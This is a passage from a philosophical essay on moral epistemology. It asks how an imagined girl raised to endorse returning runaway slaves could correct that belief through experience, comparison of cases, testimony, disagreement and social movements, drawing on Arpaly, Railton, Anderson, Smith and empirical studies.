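The third-factor replies may well succeed against skepticism, but Mara's elders could give the same kind of reply. They might say that order is good and that they have always taught whatever keeps order, so their teaching is reliable. A realist finds it much more obvious that pain is bad than that the town's order is good, but the elders would disagree. Evolution doesn't settle the matter in Mara's favor, because people probably evolved a suspicion of strangers along with their dislike of pain.

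Dale and Saad distinguish these global arguments from local ones that target particular values, such as egoism, retribution or favoring one's own species. A local argument against favoring one's own group would help Mara in the hard version, but Vavova doubts that evolution can supply one. If selection gave people a concern for those close to them, and a wider concern grew out of it, then the same explanation casts doubt on both. Mara needs evidence about the pain of slaves that doesn't come from the elders, and her own experience is the obvious source.

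### What Huck sees

Huckleberry Finn has more experience of a runaway than anyone in Mara's town. Bennett thinks Huck protects Jim out of sympathy and against his principles. Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that on the raft Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never drawn that conclusion or thought about it. Shortly before the slave hunters appear, for example, Huck tricks Jim into believing that a frightening night in the fog was only a dream. Jim is hurt and tells him that people who shame their friends are trash. Huck takes fifteen minutes to make himself apologize, but he never regrets doing it.

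Arpaly thinks that Huck lies to the slave hunters because of what he has seen in Jim, and that this is also what makes it right to protect Jim. She concludes that Huck deserves moral praise because he acts for the right reason, even though he would deny that it was right.

This seems a better account of Huck's actions than Bennett's, since Huck's sympathy depends so much on what he has noticed about Jim. His experience also gives him an independent check on his town's values, because nobody there taught him that Jim's feelings could be hurt.

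But Huck doesn't seem to learn that slavery is wrong. When he commits to helping Jim escape, he still believes he will go to hell for it. When Tom Sawyer offers to help, Huck is shocked and thinks less of him. Near the end, Jim gives up his chance of freedom to stay with Tom, who has been shot, and Huck praises Jim by saying he knew he was "white inside". Huck has learned a lot about one man and has treated him as an exception.

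Huck could therefore do right by Jim and still wrongly turn in the next runaway. He would probably find that harder than before, but he has no belief against doing it. Mara had only an evening in the barn, compared with Huck's weeks on the river, and she would have to draw a broader conclusion than he did, since V1 is about runaways in general.

### Emotion as a way of learning

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Peter Railton explains how feelings like Huck's could amount to knowledge. He argues that emotion is part of a learning system that forms expectations about how situations will go and what is good or bad in them, compares these with what happens, and adjusts them. A person may notice the result only as an uneasy feeling that she can't explain. On this view, an intuition can summarize a great deal of experience, as when a practiced driver slows down before she knows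 what bothered her about the road.

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported a well-known example in 1997. Participants drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well but lost money in the long run. Many began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned participants more carefully and found that they often knew more than the 1997 study had suggested. So it is uncertain how far the feelings preceded conscious knowledge, but they did respond to the results of earlier draws.

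An emotional system that learns from experience could correct Mara's upbringing, though perhaps slowly. Suppose the elders have taught her to expect an evening with a runaway to have a value of −1, when its real value is 0.5. If each evening moves her expectation a fifth of the way toward the real value, it rises to −0.7 after one evening and −0.46 after two, but doesn't become positive until after the fifth.

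Mara is unlikely to have five such evenings, because people avoid what they expect to go badly. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove-lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The elders taught Mara to expect too little of runaways, so she stays away from them and her expectation never changes. If they had taught her to expect too much, she would have kept meeting runaways and found out she was wrong.

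The town also controls much of the experience that shapes Mara's feelings. Suppose she holds a screaming child while the doctor sets his broken leg. She feels dreadful, but by spring he is running about, and the next time she helps the doctor she feels calmer. She has learned, correctly, that the painful treatment helps. When she reports a runaway, she may feel just as bad, but then the owner thanks her and the slave catchers take the woman out of sight. Her distress fades here too, because she never sees what happens next. Railton thinks empathy lets people learn how things go for others as well as for themselves, but Mara can learn this way only from what she sees or hears about.

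This suggests that she could follow the slave catchers and watch, so that her feelings could change in response to what she had been missing.

### Confirming and comparing

Sarah McGrath, who with Thomas Kelly raised the objection about killing at random, argues in *Moral Knowledge* (2019) that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, including by observation. McGrath holds that observing something nonmoral can support or undermine a moral claim, provided the observer has background beliefs that connect the two.

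Suppose Mara has a credence of 0.9 in V1 and thinks very highly of her grandmother. She then finds an old blanket and some letters showing that her grandmother once hid a runaway in the attic. Given her grandmother's character, Mara thinks there was a 5 percent chance that she would do this if it was wrong and a 50 percent chance if it wasn't. Mara's odds for V1 therefore fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, and her credence falls to about 0.47. Her moral view changed although she observed only a blanket and some letters. If she had been surer of V1 than of her grandmother, she might have thought less of her grandmother instead. And if her elders had chosen whom she admired, observations like this would usually have supported V1.

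In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a kind of reasoning that relies less on whom Mara admires. They argue that people often change their moral views when they notice they have judged two similar cases differently. People feel the conflict, look for something about the cases that would justify the difference, and change one of the judgments if they can't find it. This doesn't require a general principle or a complete moral theory, so it is much easier than reaching reflective equilibrium.

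Suppose Mara once hid a cooper's apprentice whose master beat him, and the whole town said she had done right. Now she sees the woman with the baby and notices the same bruises and the same flinch at footsteps. She looks for a difference. The woman's owner paid for her, but the cooper also paid the apprentice's father. The law requires the woman to go back, but it required that of the apprentice too. The woman is a slave and the apprentice wasn't, but Mara is no longer sure why that should matter when the other differences don't.

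This seems to be one of the better ways for Mara to correct V1. It begins with things she can see, it uses a judgment she already trusts, and it applies to any runaway who resembles the apprentice. She could get further this way than Huck, who never compares Jim with anyone in a way that makes him doubt slavery. But noticing the conflict doesn't determine how she will resolve it, and she could decide that she should have sent the apprentice back. Whether she does will probably depend on how strongly she feels about each case, and the town has praised her for years for what she did for the boy.

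She also has to see the two cases as alike in the first place. The elders would say that they aren't.

### Trained eyes

Gilbert Harman gave the classic example of moral observation in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You come around a corner and see children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. But Harman thought that what people observe always depends on the theories they hold. A physicist sees a trail of vapor in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", while someone who knows no physics sees only a streak. In the same way, you see cruelty because you already hold moral views on which burning a cat is cruel.

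Harman then pointed out that we normally explain why the physicist thought she saw a proton by assuming that there was one. But we seem able to explain why you thought the children were doing wrong with only facts about your upbringing and psychology, without assuming that the act was really wrong.

When the slave catchers ride in with a runaway, Mara may simply see a thief being caught, as effortlessly as you see the cruelty to the cat. If the runaway looks desperate, Mara may see illness. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away suffered from a disease, which he named drapetomania. A girl who had read Cartwright could watch a woman risk her life for freedom and feel sorry that nobody had treated her before she ran.

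Upbringing also affects sympathy, including how people perceive a victim's pain. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues reported in 2016 that about half of the white medical students and residents they studied held at least one false belief about biological differences between black and white people, such as that black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a black patient's pain lower than a white patient's. Peter Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues found in 2019 that white participants needed to see a stronger expression on a black face than on a white one to recognize pain.

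Still, an upbringing controls some parts of experience much less than others. Mara's elders have the least control over how her own pain feels. They also have little control over whether she hears a scream or sees blood on a shirt, though they can try to keep her away from both. They have more influence over how much pain she thinks the scream expresses, and the most over what she thinks the pain means, for example that the woman deserves it or is better off for it.

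In the studies of pain, participants underestimated black people's pain but still recognized it when it was strong enough. This is probably the most useful finding for Mara. Her training might keep her from recognizing a slight wince as pain, but what happens to recaptured runaways is usually severe. If she attends to the things her elders control least, and distrusts her first impression of what those things mean, she can learn that returning runaways causes terrible pain, even if everyone she knows has denied it.

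Harman's explanation also fits some of Mara's reactions better than others. Her upbringing fully explains why she sees a thief when the slave catchers ride in. It doesn't explain her reaction in the barn, which went against what the adults had taught her, as the young Twain's reaction to the killing of a slave did. The woman herself most likely caused Mara's reaction, but her fear and pain may have been enough to cause it, without any further fact about wrongness. If so, the reaction is good evidence that the woman was suffering and only indirect evidence that returning her is wrong.

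### From pain to wrongness

Mara felt equally dreadful when the doctor set the boy's leg, and setting it was right. So she can't go straight from someone's pain to the conclusion that whoever caused it did wrong. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers on morality slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Mara needs an argument something like this:

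- Returning this woman causes her great pain.
- Great pain is bad, whoever feels it.
- Causing it is wrong without a good enough reason.
- The owner's claim to her is not a good enough reason.
- So returning her is wrong.

Only the claim that returning the woman causes her great pain is something Mara can observe.

Mara's experience gives some support to the claim that pain is bad whoever feels it. When she burns her hand, the pain seems bad because of how it feels, and she can mind it without remembering that she is free or belongs to the town. If the woman's pain feels much the same, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be bad too. Thomas Nagel argued along these lines in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). An egoist could answer that Mara has learned only that her own pain is bad for her. Her elders can't give this answer, because they think she should relieve a neighbor's pain as well as her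 own. They already accept that pain can matter to someone who doesn't feel it, so they would have to explain why it stops mattering when the person in pain is a slave.

The elders would accept that causing pain needs a good reason, since that belief is why they praised Mara for hiding the apprentice. They would reject the claim about the owner, and Mara can't find out what ownership justifies by looking at the woman's injuries. But she can compare cases again. She didn't think that the cooper's payment entitled him to beat the boy and have him back, and she wouldn't accept that anyone's payment could entitle them to do this to her. The elders can reply that slaves are different, but they would have to name a difference that justifies the treatment without assuming V1.

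## Correction by other people

The woman in the barn could change Mara's mind about V1 in three ways. She could say that returning runaways is wrong, and Mara could take her word for it. She could argue with Mara, who might become less sure simply because a sensible person disagrees. Or she could fight the slave catchers and run away again, which would make it harder for the town to treat returning her as a routine chore. All three are forms of social correction, in which other people change a person's values, and Mara's upbringing interferes with each of them.

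### Taking someone's word for it

Moral deference means believing a moral claim because somebody else says it is true. Children do it all the time, but many philosophers are uneasy about adults who do. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realized that eating it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her it is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding because she can't explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for similar cases.

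If Mara took the woman's word about V1, she would be in Eleanor's position. She would stop returning runaways, but she might still see nothing wrong with buying a slave. That is a shortcoming, though a small one compared with believing V1. In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, Karen Jones (1999) defends deferring to others in a case closer to Mara's. Peter lives in a housing cooperative with several women and is bad at noticing when an applicant for a room is sexist. Jones argues that he should trust the women's judgment because they are better at this than he is.

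Mara has trouble finding the right person to trust because V3 already requires her to trust the elders about what is good. If she asks them whether to listen to runaways, they will say no. She could instead look for whoever has the best record on moral questions, but she would have to judge the answers herself. If she asked everyone she knows ten questions and compared their answers with her own, the elders, who taught her those answers, would get ten out of ten, and the Quaker girl might get seven. Nguyen raised the same worry, that perhaps no test can identify moral experts, and Sarah McGrath has pointed out that it isn't limited to people like Mara.

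V3 leaves a gap, however, because it covers only what is good. The woman in the barn has more authority than the elders on what an owner does to a runaway who comes back, if an owner has done it to her. Mara can believe her account without deferring to her on any moral question, and can check part of it by looking for scars on the woman's back. To close the gap, the elders would also have to teach that slaves lie. Slave states wrote a similar idea into law when they barred Black people from testifying against white people in court.

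### Disagreeing with an equal

Disagreement can give Mara a reason to doubt V1 even if she takes nobody's word for anything. Philosophers usually discuss disagreement between epistemic peers, who have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who have been right equally often in the past each work out in their heads each person's share of a dinner bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. On the conciliatory view, each should become less confident and move toward the other's answer. Adam Elga defends a strong version, on which a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own.

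On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep her opinion when someone disagrees with her. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what she should believe depends on what her evidence supports. If two friends add the same numbers and get different sums, and one of them did the arithmetic correctly, the other's mistake doesn't change the correct total.

Suppose Mara has a credence of 0.9 in V1 and the Quaker girl has a credence of 0.1. If they treat each other as peers and split the difference, both end at 0.5. This would help the next runaway Mara meets, since even a little doubt gives Mara enough reason to keep quiet. But it would also make the Quaker girl unsure, even though she was right. The steadfast view would let her keep her credence, but in practice it would also prevent Mara from being corrected, because Mara too thinks that she is the one who reasoned well.

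Splitting the difference causes another problem when Mara goes home. If she meets five neighbors, each with a credence of 0.9, and splits the difference each time, her credence climbs from 0.5 back to about 0.89. If she had met the neighbors first and the Quaker girl last, she would have ended at 0.5 after hearing the same opinions. She can largely avoid this by counting her neighbors as one opinion, since they all learned V1 from the elders.

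Mara first has to recognize the Quaker girl as a peer. Elga noticed that people who disagree about one moral question, such as abortion, usually disagree about many related ones, so each can take the other's answers as evidence of poor judgment. The girl will fail if Mara tests her with questions about property, obedience and the Bible, but she will pass if Mara looks at things that don't depend on V1, such as whether she checks her facts, admits mistakes and has anything to gain from her opinion. The second test seems fairer, and it fits Vavova's demand for independent reasons. But Mara couldn't use it well if the elders had taught her that only fools admit mistakes.

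The woman in the barn knows far more about slavery than Mara does and has far more to lose, so she isn't Mara's peer. Under Rawls's conditions, that stake would count against her. But the owners have a stake too, and there is some reason to think theirs damages judgment more.

### What power does to moral beliefs

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power over others tend to misjudge what they owe those people. Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, sets out this account in detail before criticizing it. Following the pragmatist John Dewey, Anderson claims that people who can enforce their demands find it extraordinarily hard to tell what they want from what is right. When a moral principle conflicts with their interests, they distort the principle, or the facts it applies to, so that they have to give up less, often without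 noticing. Privileged groups do the same, and their members confirm each other's mistakes.

An experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues supports the psychological part of this. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), they gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and randomly assigned them to play the plaintiff or the defendant. The students guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for accuracy. Among students who knew their roles before reading the file, those playing the plaintiff guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant. Of the pairs who learned their roles only after reading it, 94 percent settled, compared with 72 percent of those who learned them before. Unlike slaveholders, who held their role for life, the students held theirs for only an afternoon, and it still changed what seemed fair to them.

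One of Anderson's examples is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery and had no plantation to protect. He accepted that slavery violated universal human rights, but in 1781 he proposed freeing the slaves over several decades. He imagined that if they were freed at once, they would take revenge and the colonial economy would collapse. He also imagined that their masters, whom he knew to be guilty of rape and murder, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson contrasts this with his writing on women, who he thought should have equal rights immediately because denying them those rights was a violation.

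Condorcet had the right principle in both cases but made up facts that excused him from applying it in one. Mara could do the same with V2. She could believe that relieving anyone's pain is good and still return runaways, if she imagined they would starve on their own.

White abolitionists kept making mistakes of this kind after emancipation. When freed people worked shorter hours and grew food for themselves instead of sugar for export, many white observers concluded that they were lazy and not ready for freedom. Anderson points out that the same observers admired white men for being their own bosses.

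### What argument failed to do

Slaveholders heard moral arguments against slavery for decades. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson claims that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to change their minds. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, but a slaveholder could accept it and answer that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. They also appealed to human equality before God, but he could answer that this equality applied only in the next life. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favor the abolitionists either, since many of them shared the slaveholders' racist and Biblical premises.

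Argument sometimes worked, but slowly. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) discusses William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who was shaken by an antislavery argument in 1835 but went on justifying slavery. He eventually changed his mind, moved to Ohio, bought back slaves he had sold and freed them. His slaves had to wait years for this, and most slaveholders who met the same arguments never did the same.

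Anderson thinks the resistance of the oppressed supplied what argument lacked. She calls this resistance contention. It includes every way people oppose the rules others impose on them, from complaints and petitions to boycotts, escape and revolt. Contention makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual, so they finally have a motive to listen. It also gives them information. The Virginia writer George Fitzhugh argued that slaves were better off than free workers in the North. Anderson answers that a steady stream of slaves escaped north, while no free workers went south and asked to become slaves.

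She gives other cases. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves broke tools, ran away and defended themselves, and the authorities responded by granting some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a way to complain about abuse. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to see slavery as cruelty and to offer pity and protection, by demanding full political and legal rights instead. Mara most needs this last kind of correction, because someone who feels sorry for runaways may still think that others should decide what happens to them.

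Anderson treats escape as moral evidence partly because she is a contractualist. She thinks right principles are those that everyone could will together, and a slave who runs away shows that not everyone could will slavery. A moral realist would see the escape as less direct evidence, because it shows that slavery is miserable, and Mara still needs the premise that this misery matters.

People can misread even direct evidence. Samuel Cartwright had the same stream of escapes to explain as Anderson does, and he diagnosed the runaways with a disease. Mara's elders could say that the woman in the barn ran because a Quaker had lied to her. That story could explain one escape, but each new one makes it harder to believe, especially if the runaways come from farms that no Quaker has visited.

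### How Britain turned against the slave trade

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship before he became a priest. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarizes a lecture by Anderson, he was deeply religious at the time and had no scruples about the slave trade. He left the sea in 1754 but, despite his faith and his memories of the trade, published his pamphlet against it only in 1788, when a movement against it was under way.

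The Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade began work in 1787. The thesis *The Mobilisation of British Public Opinion Against the Slave Trade and Slavery* describes the early campaign as small and reliant on a close network of trusted contacts. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson says that the British abolitionists "essentially invented the social movement". They set up local chapters, collected documentary evidence, sent speakers on book tours and told members how their legislators had voted. The campaign grew quickly. About 400,000 people signed petitions in 1792, and many households gave up sugar. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807.

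Tam accepts most of this history but denies that it fits Anderson's account. Anderson requires the oppressed to take part equally and directly, but most of the campaigners, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons who spoke for slaves in distant colonies. Tam also doubts that moral error was the obstacle to abolition. Many Britons arguably already knew that slavery was wrong and went along with it because other Britons did. On this view, the campaign succeeded by making the trade a matter of national shame, which gave people a reason as Britons to oppose it.

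The objection is strong for the law of 1807, though some former slaves did campaign in Britain. Olaudah Equiano published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. The objection is weaker for the law of 1833, which ended slavery in most of the empire. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica stopped work and rebelled, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. The revolt made it much harder to claim in London that the slaves were content or that slavery could continue peacefully. The historian Seymour Drescher has estimated that about one in five British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833.

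Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia, also in 1831, had nearly the opposite effect. The state legislature debated ending slavery, decided against it and placed new restrictions on Black preachers. Slaveholders had great power in that legislature, whereas most British voters owned no slaves. This suggests that contention works best when it reaches people with power but less at stake, and that it may harden those with the most to lose. Mara owns no slaves, so she is more like a British voter than a slaveholder.

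The correction was also incomplete. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, made much the same mistake as Condorcet. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* quotes him as writing in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom.

It isn't clear how strongly one success supports the method's reliability. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown connects the timing of the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argues that abolition was never inevitable, because slaves rebelled in many societies but a lasting movement to ban slavery started only once. If he is right, contention usually failed for thousands of years. Contention may still correct moral bias better than argument does, as Anderson holds, but Mara couldn't count on it.

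### Open debate, ideal conversation and institutions

John Stuart Mill relied much more on argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), he gave several reasons against silencing an opinion. It may be true, and whoever suppresses it assumes that he can't be mistaken. It may be partly true. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it will hold their own view as a prejudice and slowly forget what it means. Mill thought people correct their mistakes through both discussion and experience, because they need discussion to interpret experience. He also insisted that people hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, not from their own teachers.

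This is good advice for Mara, who has heard the case against V1 only from a preacher who was refuting it. It also gives Mill a partial answer to Anderson. Argument may have failed in the American South because it never got a fair chance. In 1835, for example, a mob in Charleston seized abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. But free speech alone wouldn't have brought the slaves into the debate. They could not safely speak, and few could vote, publish or attend a meeting even where abolitionists could.

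In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher describes an ideal conversation that includes everyone a decision affects. No participant relies on false factual beliefs, and all are prepared to treat each other's wishes partly as their own. Kitcher argues that people make moral progress when they move toward what such a conversation would support.

Nobody can hold this conversation, so someone has to imagine it. If Mara tries, she will have to supply the runaways' side herself, and she may well have them say what the elders claim slaves would say. Condorcet did something similar when he imagined what freed slaves would do. Anderson argues that because people often regret decisions they considered carefully, they should trust imagined deliberation even less. Kitcher's ideal is more useful for noticing who is absent. Mara can see that no runaway has ever spoken at a town meeting, even if she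 has no idea what one would say.

Allen Buchanan asks which institutions help people reach true beliefs and which spread false ones. In *Political Liberalism and Social Epistemology* (2004), he describes growing up in the segregated American South. He left at eighteen and gradually realized that much of what he had learned about Black people was false. He felt betrayed because the people he most trusted, including his parents, pastor and teachers, had taught him these errors. Buchanan argues that someone with decent motives can do terrible things if the institutions around her teach her falsehoods. Free expression helps, but it may not be enough without independent experts and a habit of questioning authority.

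In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Russell Powell add that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe. Leaders who want to prevent this can present outsiders as carriers of disease or a physical threat. The elders' false story about runaways poisoning wells would be a very effective way to do this. It would make Mara less willing to listen and keep her from meeting the people who could tell her it was false.

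### Meeting the people one was taught to despise

Meeting people from another group tends to reduce prejudice against them. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies of contact between groups, with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries. In 94 percent of the samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The average correlation was −0.21, so contact accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. But most of the studies were not experiments, and people who are already less prejudiced may seek out more contact.

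In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) applied a stricter standard. They found only 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day after contact began. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had contact was less prejudiced than about 65 percent of those who didn't. For racial and ethnic prejudice, the effect was 0.28, or about 61 percent. None of the studies looked at racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, so there is little direct evidence about whether contact would change the elders.

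White people in Twain's Hannibal had plenty of contact with slaves, but it corrected very little. Gordon Allport, who proposed the contact hypothesis in 1954, might have predicted this. He thought contact works best when people have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. Slavery meets none of these conditions, except that masters could force slaves to cooperate. Pettigrew and Tropp found that these conditions strengthen the effect but aren't necessary. An evening of talking in a barn comes closer to Allport's conditions than years of giving orders, though Mara and the woman don't have equal status.

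People may also not apply what they learn from contact outside the setting where they learned it. Salma Mousa (2020) ran a soccer league for Iraqi Christians who had fled the Islamic State, and randomly assigned them to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Players with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award, and to train with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and their attitudes toward Muslims in general didn't change consistently. The same thing happened to Huck to a greater degree, since learning a great deal about Jim taught him very little about slavery.

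### Learning what the neighbors really think

If Tam is right about Britain, some of Mara's neighbors may already doubt V1 and keep quiet because they think everyone else believes it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied a similar situation in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives took a job. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same neighborhood. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 percent of the others in the room would agree.

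The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of those who had learned the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 percent had interviewed for one, compared with 6 percent and 1 percent of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives were working outside the home was too small to be statistically reliable.

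This was a cheap and effective way to change what people did, but most of the men already held the better view. In a town where nearly everyone truly believed V1, an accurate survey would make Mara more confident in it. If many people privately doubted V1, the survey could make them more willing to act on their doubts. Mara would still learn nothing new about runaways, but a few open dissenters might make her more willing to consider the case against V1.

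### When the same pressures spread error

Each of these methods can also work against the truth. People who dislike immigrants, for example, can learn that others share their view. Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin (2020) found this reverse of the Saudi result in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they offered Americans a chance to direct a donation to an anti-immigrant organization. When participants thought the researchers might contact them about their choice, 34 percent agreed, compared with 46 percent of those who had first learned that Donald Trump was certain to win their state.

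Movements can be as mistaken as crowds. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, white Southerners formed Citizens' Councils, which held meetings, printed pamphlets and used boycotts to punish Black families who wanted their children in white schools. Anderson concedes that movements are not inherently progressive. When her interviewer remarked that gun-rights campaigners also use the abolitionists' methods, she suggested asking whether a movement speaks truth to power.

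That test helps only if people can tell what is true and who has power. The Citizens' Councils saw themselves as victims of a powerful federal government. A better question is probably whether the people a rule burdens most can safely criticize it. Black families in Mississippi couldn't criticize the Councils without risking their jobs. Mara can see that no runaway can safely answer her elders, even before she knows who is right. But this question doesn't help with infants and animals, who can't argue or organize.

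Someone could also object that Anderson calls these changes corrections only because she already thinks slavery is wrong. Anderson recognizes this problem and tries to judge the process rather than the result. She compares contention to a placebo-controlled trial, in which researchers hide who received the real drug so that their hopes can't influence what they see. She says the results of such a trial are more reliable, though not necessarily true.

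The comparison is fair up to a point. The bargaining experiment shows that interests distort judgments of what is fair, and one can accept that finding without first deciding whether slavery is wrong. So it makes sense to give less weight to what slaveholders said about slavery. But removing a bias improves a judgment only if there is a correct answer, and Anderson's studies of emancipation can't settle whether there is one. At best, her method could bring Mara to practical certainty, not epistemic certainty, by giving the people most likely to recognize her mistakes a real chance to show them to her.

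### Not wanting to know

Mara may not take that chance. Moody-Adams uses the term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know what one can and should know. People may do this by using euphemisms for what they do, telling others to get something done without telling them how, or asking no questions when they suspect they won't like the answers. Moody-Adams also includes refusing to consider that one's own way of life might be mistaken. She was responding partly to Michael Slote, who had suggested that the ancient Greeks were unable to see that slavery was wrong.

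People avoid knowledge that would make selfishness uncomfortable. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let players choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When players knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1, and taking $5 would leave the stranger with $5, 74 percent took the $5. In another version, players did not know whether taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of the 32 players, 14 never clicked it.

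This makes some of Mara's ignorance look less innocent. At six she had no choice about what she heard, and a child who has never met a dissenter isn't avoiding one. By sixteen she has watched the slave catchers ride off with people many times. If she always finds a reason to be indoors when they come back through town, she probably suspects something. But it is hard to tell innocent ignorance from avoidance, because V3 leads her to believe sincerely that the elders have looked into the matter, which leaves her no particular reason to look into it herself.

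If Mara can't see what is wrong with V1, someone has to give her new experiences or concepts. If she is choosing not to look, more evidence may only give her more to avoid, and someone has to make it harder for her to look away. This may be part of what movements do. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* describes progressive movements as sources of constructive moral inquiry as well as political action. In 1788 British abolitionists began to circulate a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed rows of people packed into its hold. Once that print hung in taverns and parlors, people who wanted to remain ignorant had to make an effort. Mara's elders can keep such prints out of town, but they can't easily stop her from asking the slave catchers what happens to the people they take back.

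## Whether there is a moral truth to converge on

Mara asks the slave catchers, and they tell her. Over the next ten years she talks to runaways, reads the Quakers' pamphlets and the preacher's replies, and thinks through the arguments in every order she can. By then she has no false beliefs about slavery, and she knows how badly the people she returns will suffer. But in the hard version she learned to care only about her own people's pain, and she still holds V1. Further reflection no longer changes her mind, so her view has converged to rest.

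Most readers will think she is still wrong, but it isn't obvious what her mistake is, because she has the facts right and her values fit together. Philosophers' answers depend on what they think moral truth is, and some would say she isn't making a mistake.

### Truth that depends on agreement

In *The Independence of Moral Theory*, a 1974 address, Rawls suggested that whether objective moral truths exist seems to depend on how far rational people would agree after reaching wide reflective equilibrium. Suppose the Quaker girl has reflected for as long as Mara and still thinks V1 is wicked. If nobody could ever bring them to agree, then on Rawls's suggestion there may be no objective truth about V1, in which case Mara would be neither right nor mistaken.

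Michael Smith built a more detailed theory on a similar idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and partly abandoned it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He held that a state of the world is desirable only if every fully rational agent would want it. Fully rational agents know which means lead to which ends, and their desires are general, coherent and unified. Smith thought that moral reasons apply to people whatever they happen to want, so on his view Mara's desire to see runaways returned can't justify V1 by itself.

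Smith also thought that agreement among actual people would not be enough. Suppose everyone alive would, after perfect reflection, want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be accidental, since other possible people would want something else. Smith therefore required agreement among all possible fully rational agents, which is a very demanding condition. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith justified neither the claim that reasons require such agreement nor the claim that we should expect it.

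If all fully rational agents would want runaways left free, V1 is false, and Mara isn't fully rational, even if nobody can point to her error. But if she is fully rational, the agents don't all agree, and there is no moral fact about V1 for anyone. The Quaker's claim that returning runaways is wrong then fails along with V1. A single fully rational slave catcher could cause this, even if he were only possible and didn't exist. Smith says it is no surprise that some philosophers took his book to support error theory, the view that ordinary moral claims are never true.

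Smith had hoped to avoid this result. He expected that as religion lost influence and people got better at critical thinking, moral arguments would improve, beliefs about what is desirable would follow the arguments, and desires would follow the beliefs. He now calls this attempt "a failure" because of the garbage problem that Kelly and McGrath raised. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and find grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. We can't say which of them reasons ideally without knowing whose premises deserve belief, and that apparently requires already knowing the moral facts.

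In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say who was guilty without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. Mara's case has the same problem, because the Quaker sees clear groupthink in Mara's town and the elders would say the same about a Quaker meeting.

Greater coherence may not help either. *Moral Rationalism and the Normative Status of Desiderative Coherence* (2010) argues that rationality doesn't require desires to be coherent, though coherence is often useful and sometimes morally valuable. A person can want both to travel and to stay at home without being irrational. If this is right, Smith couldn't use coherence to show that rational agents must want the same things.

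### Why ask what an ideal agent would want?

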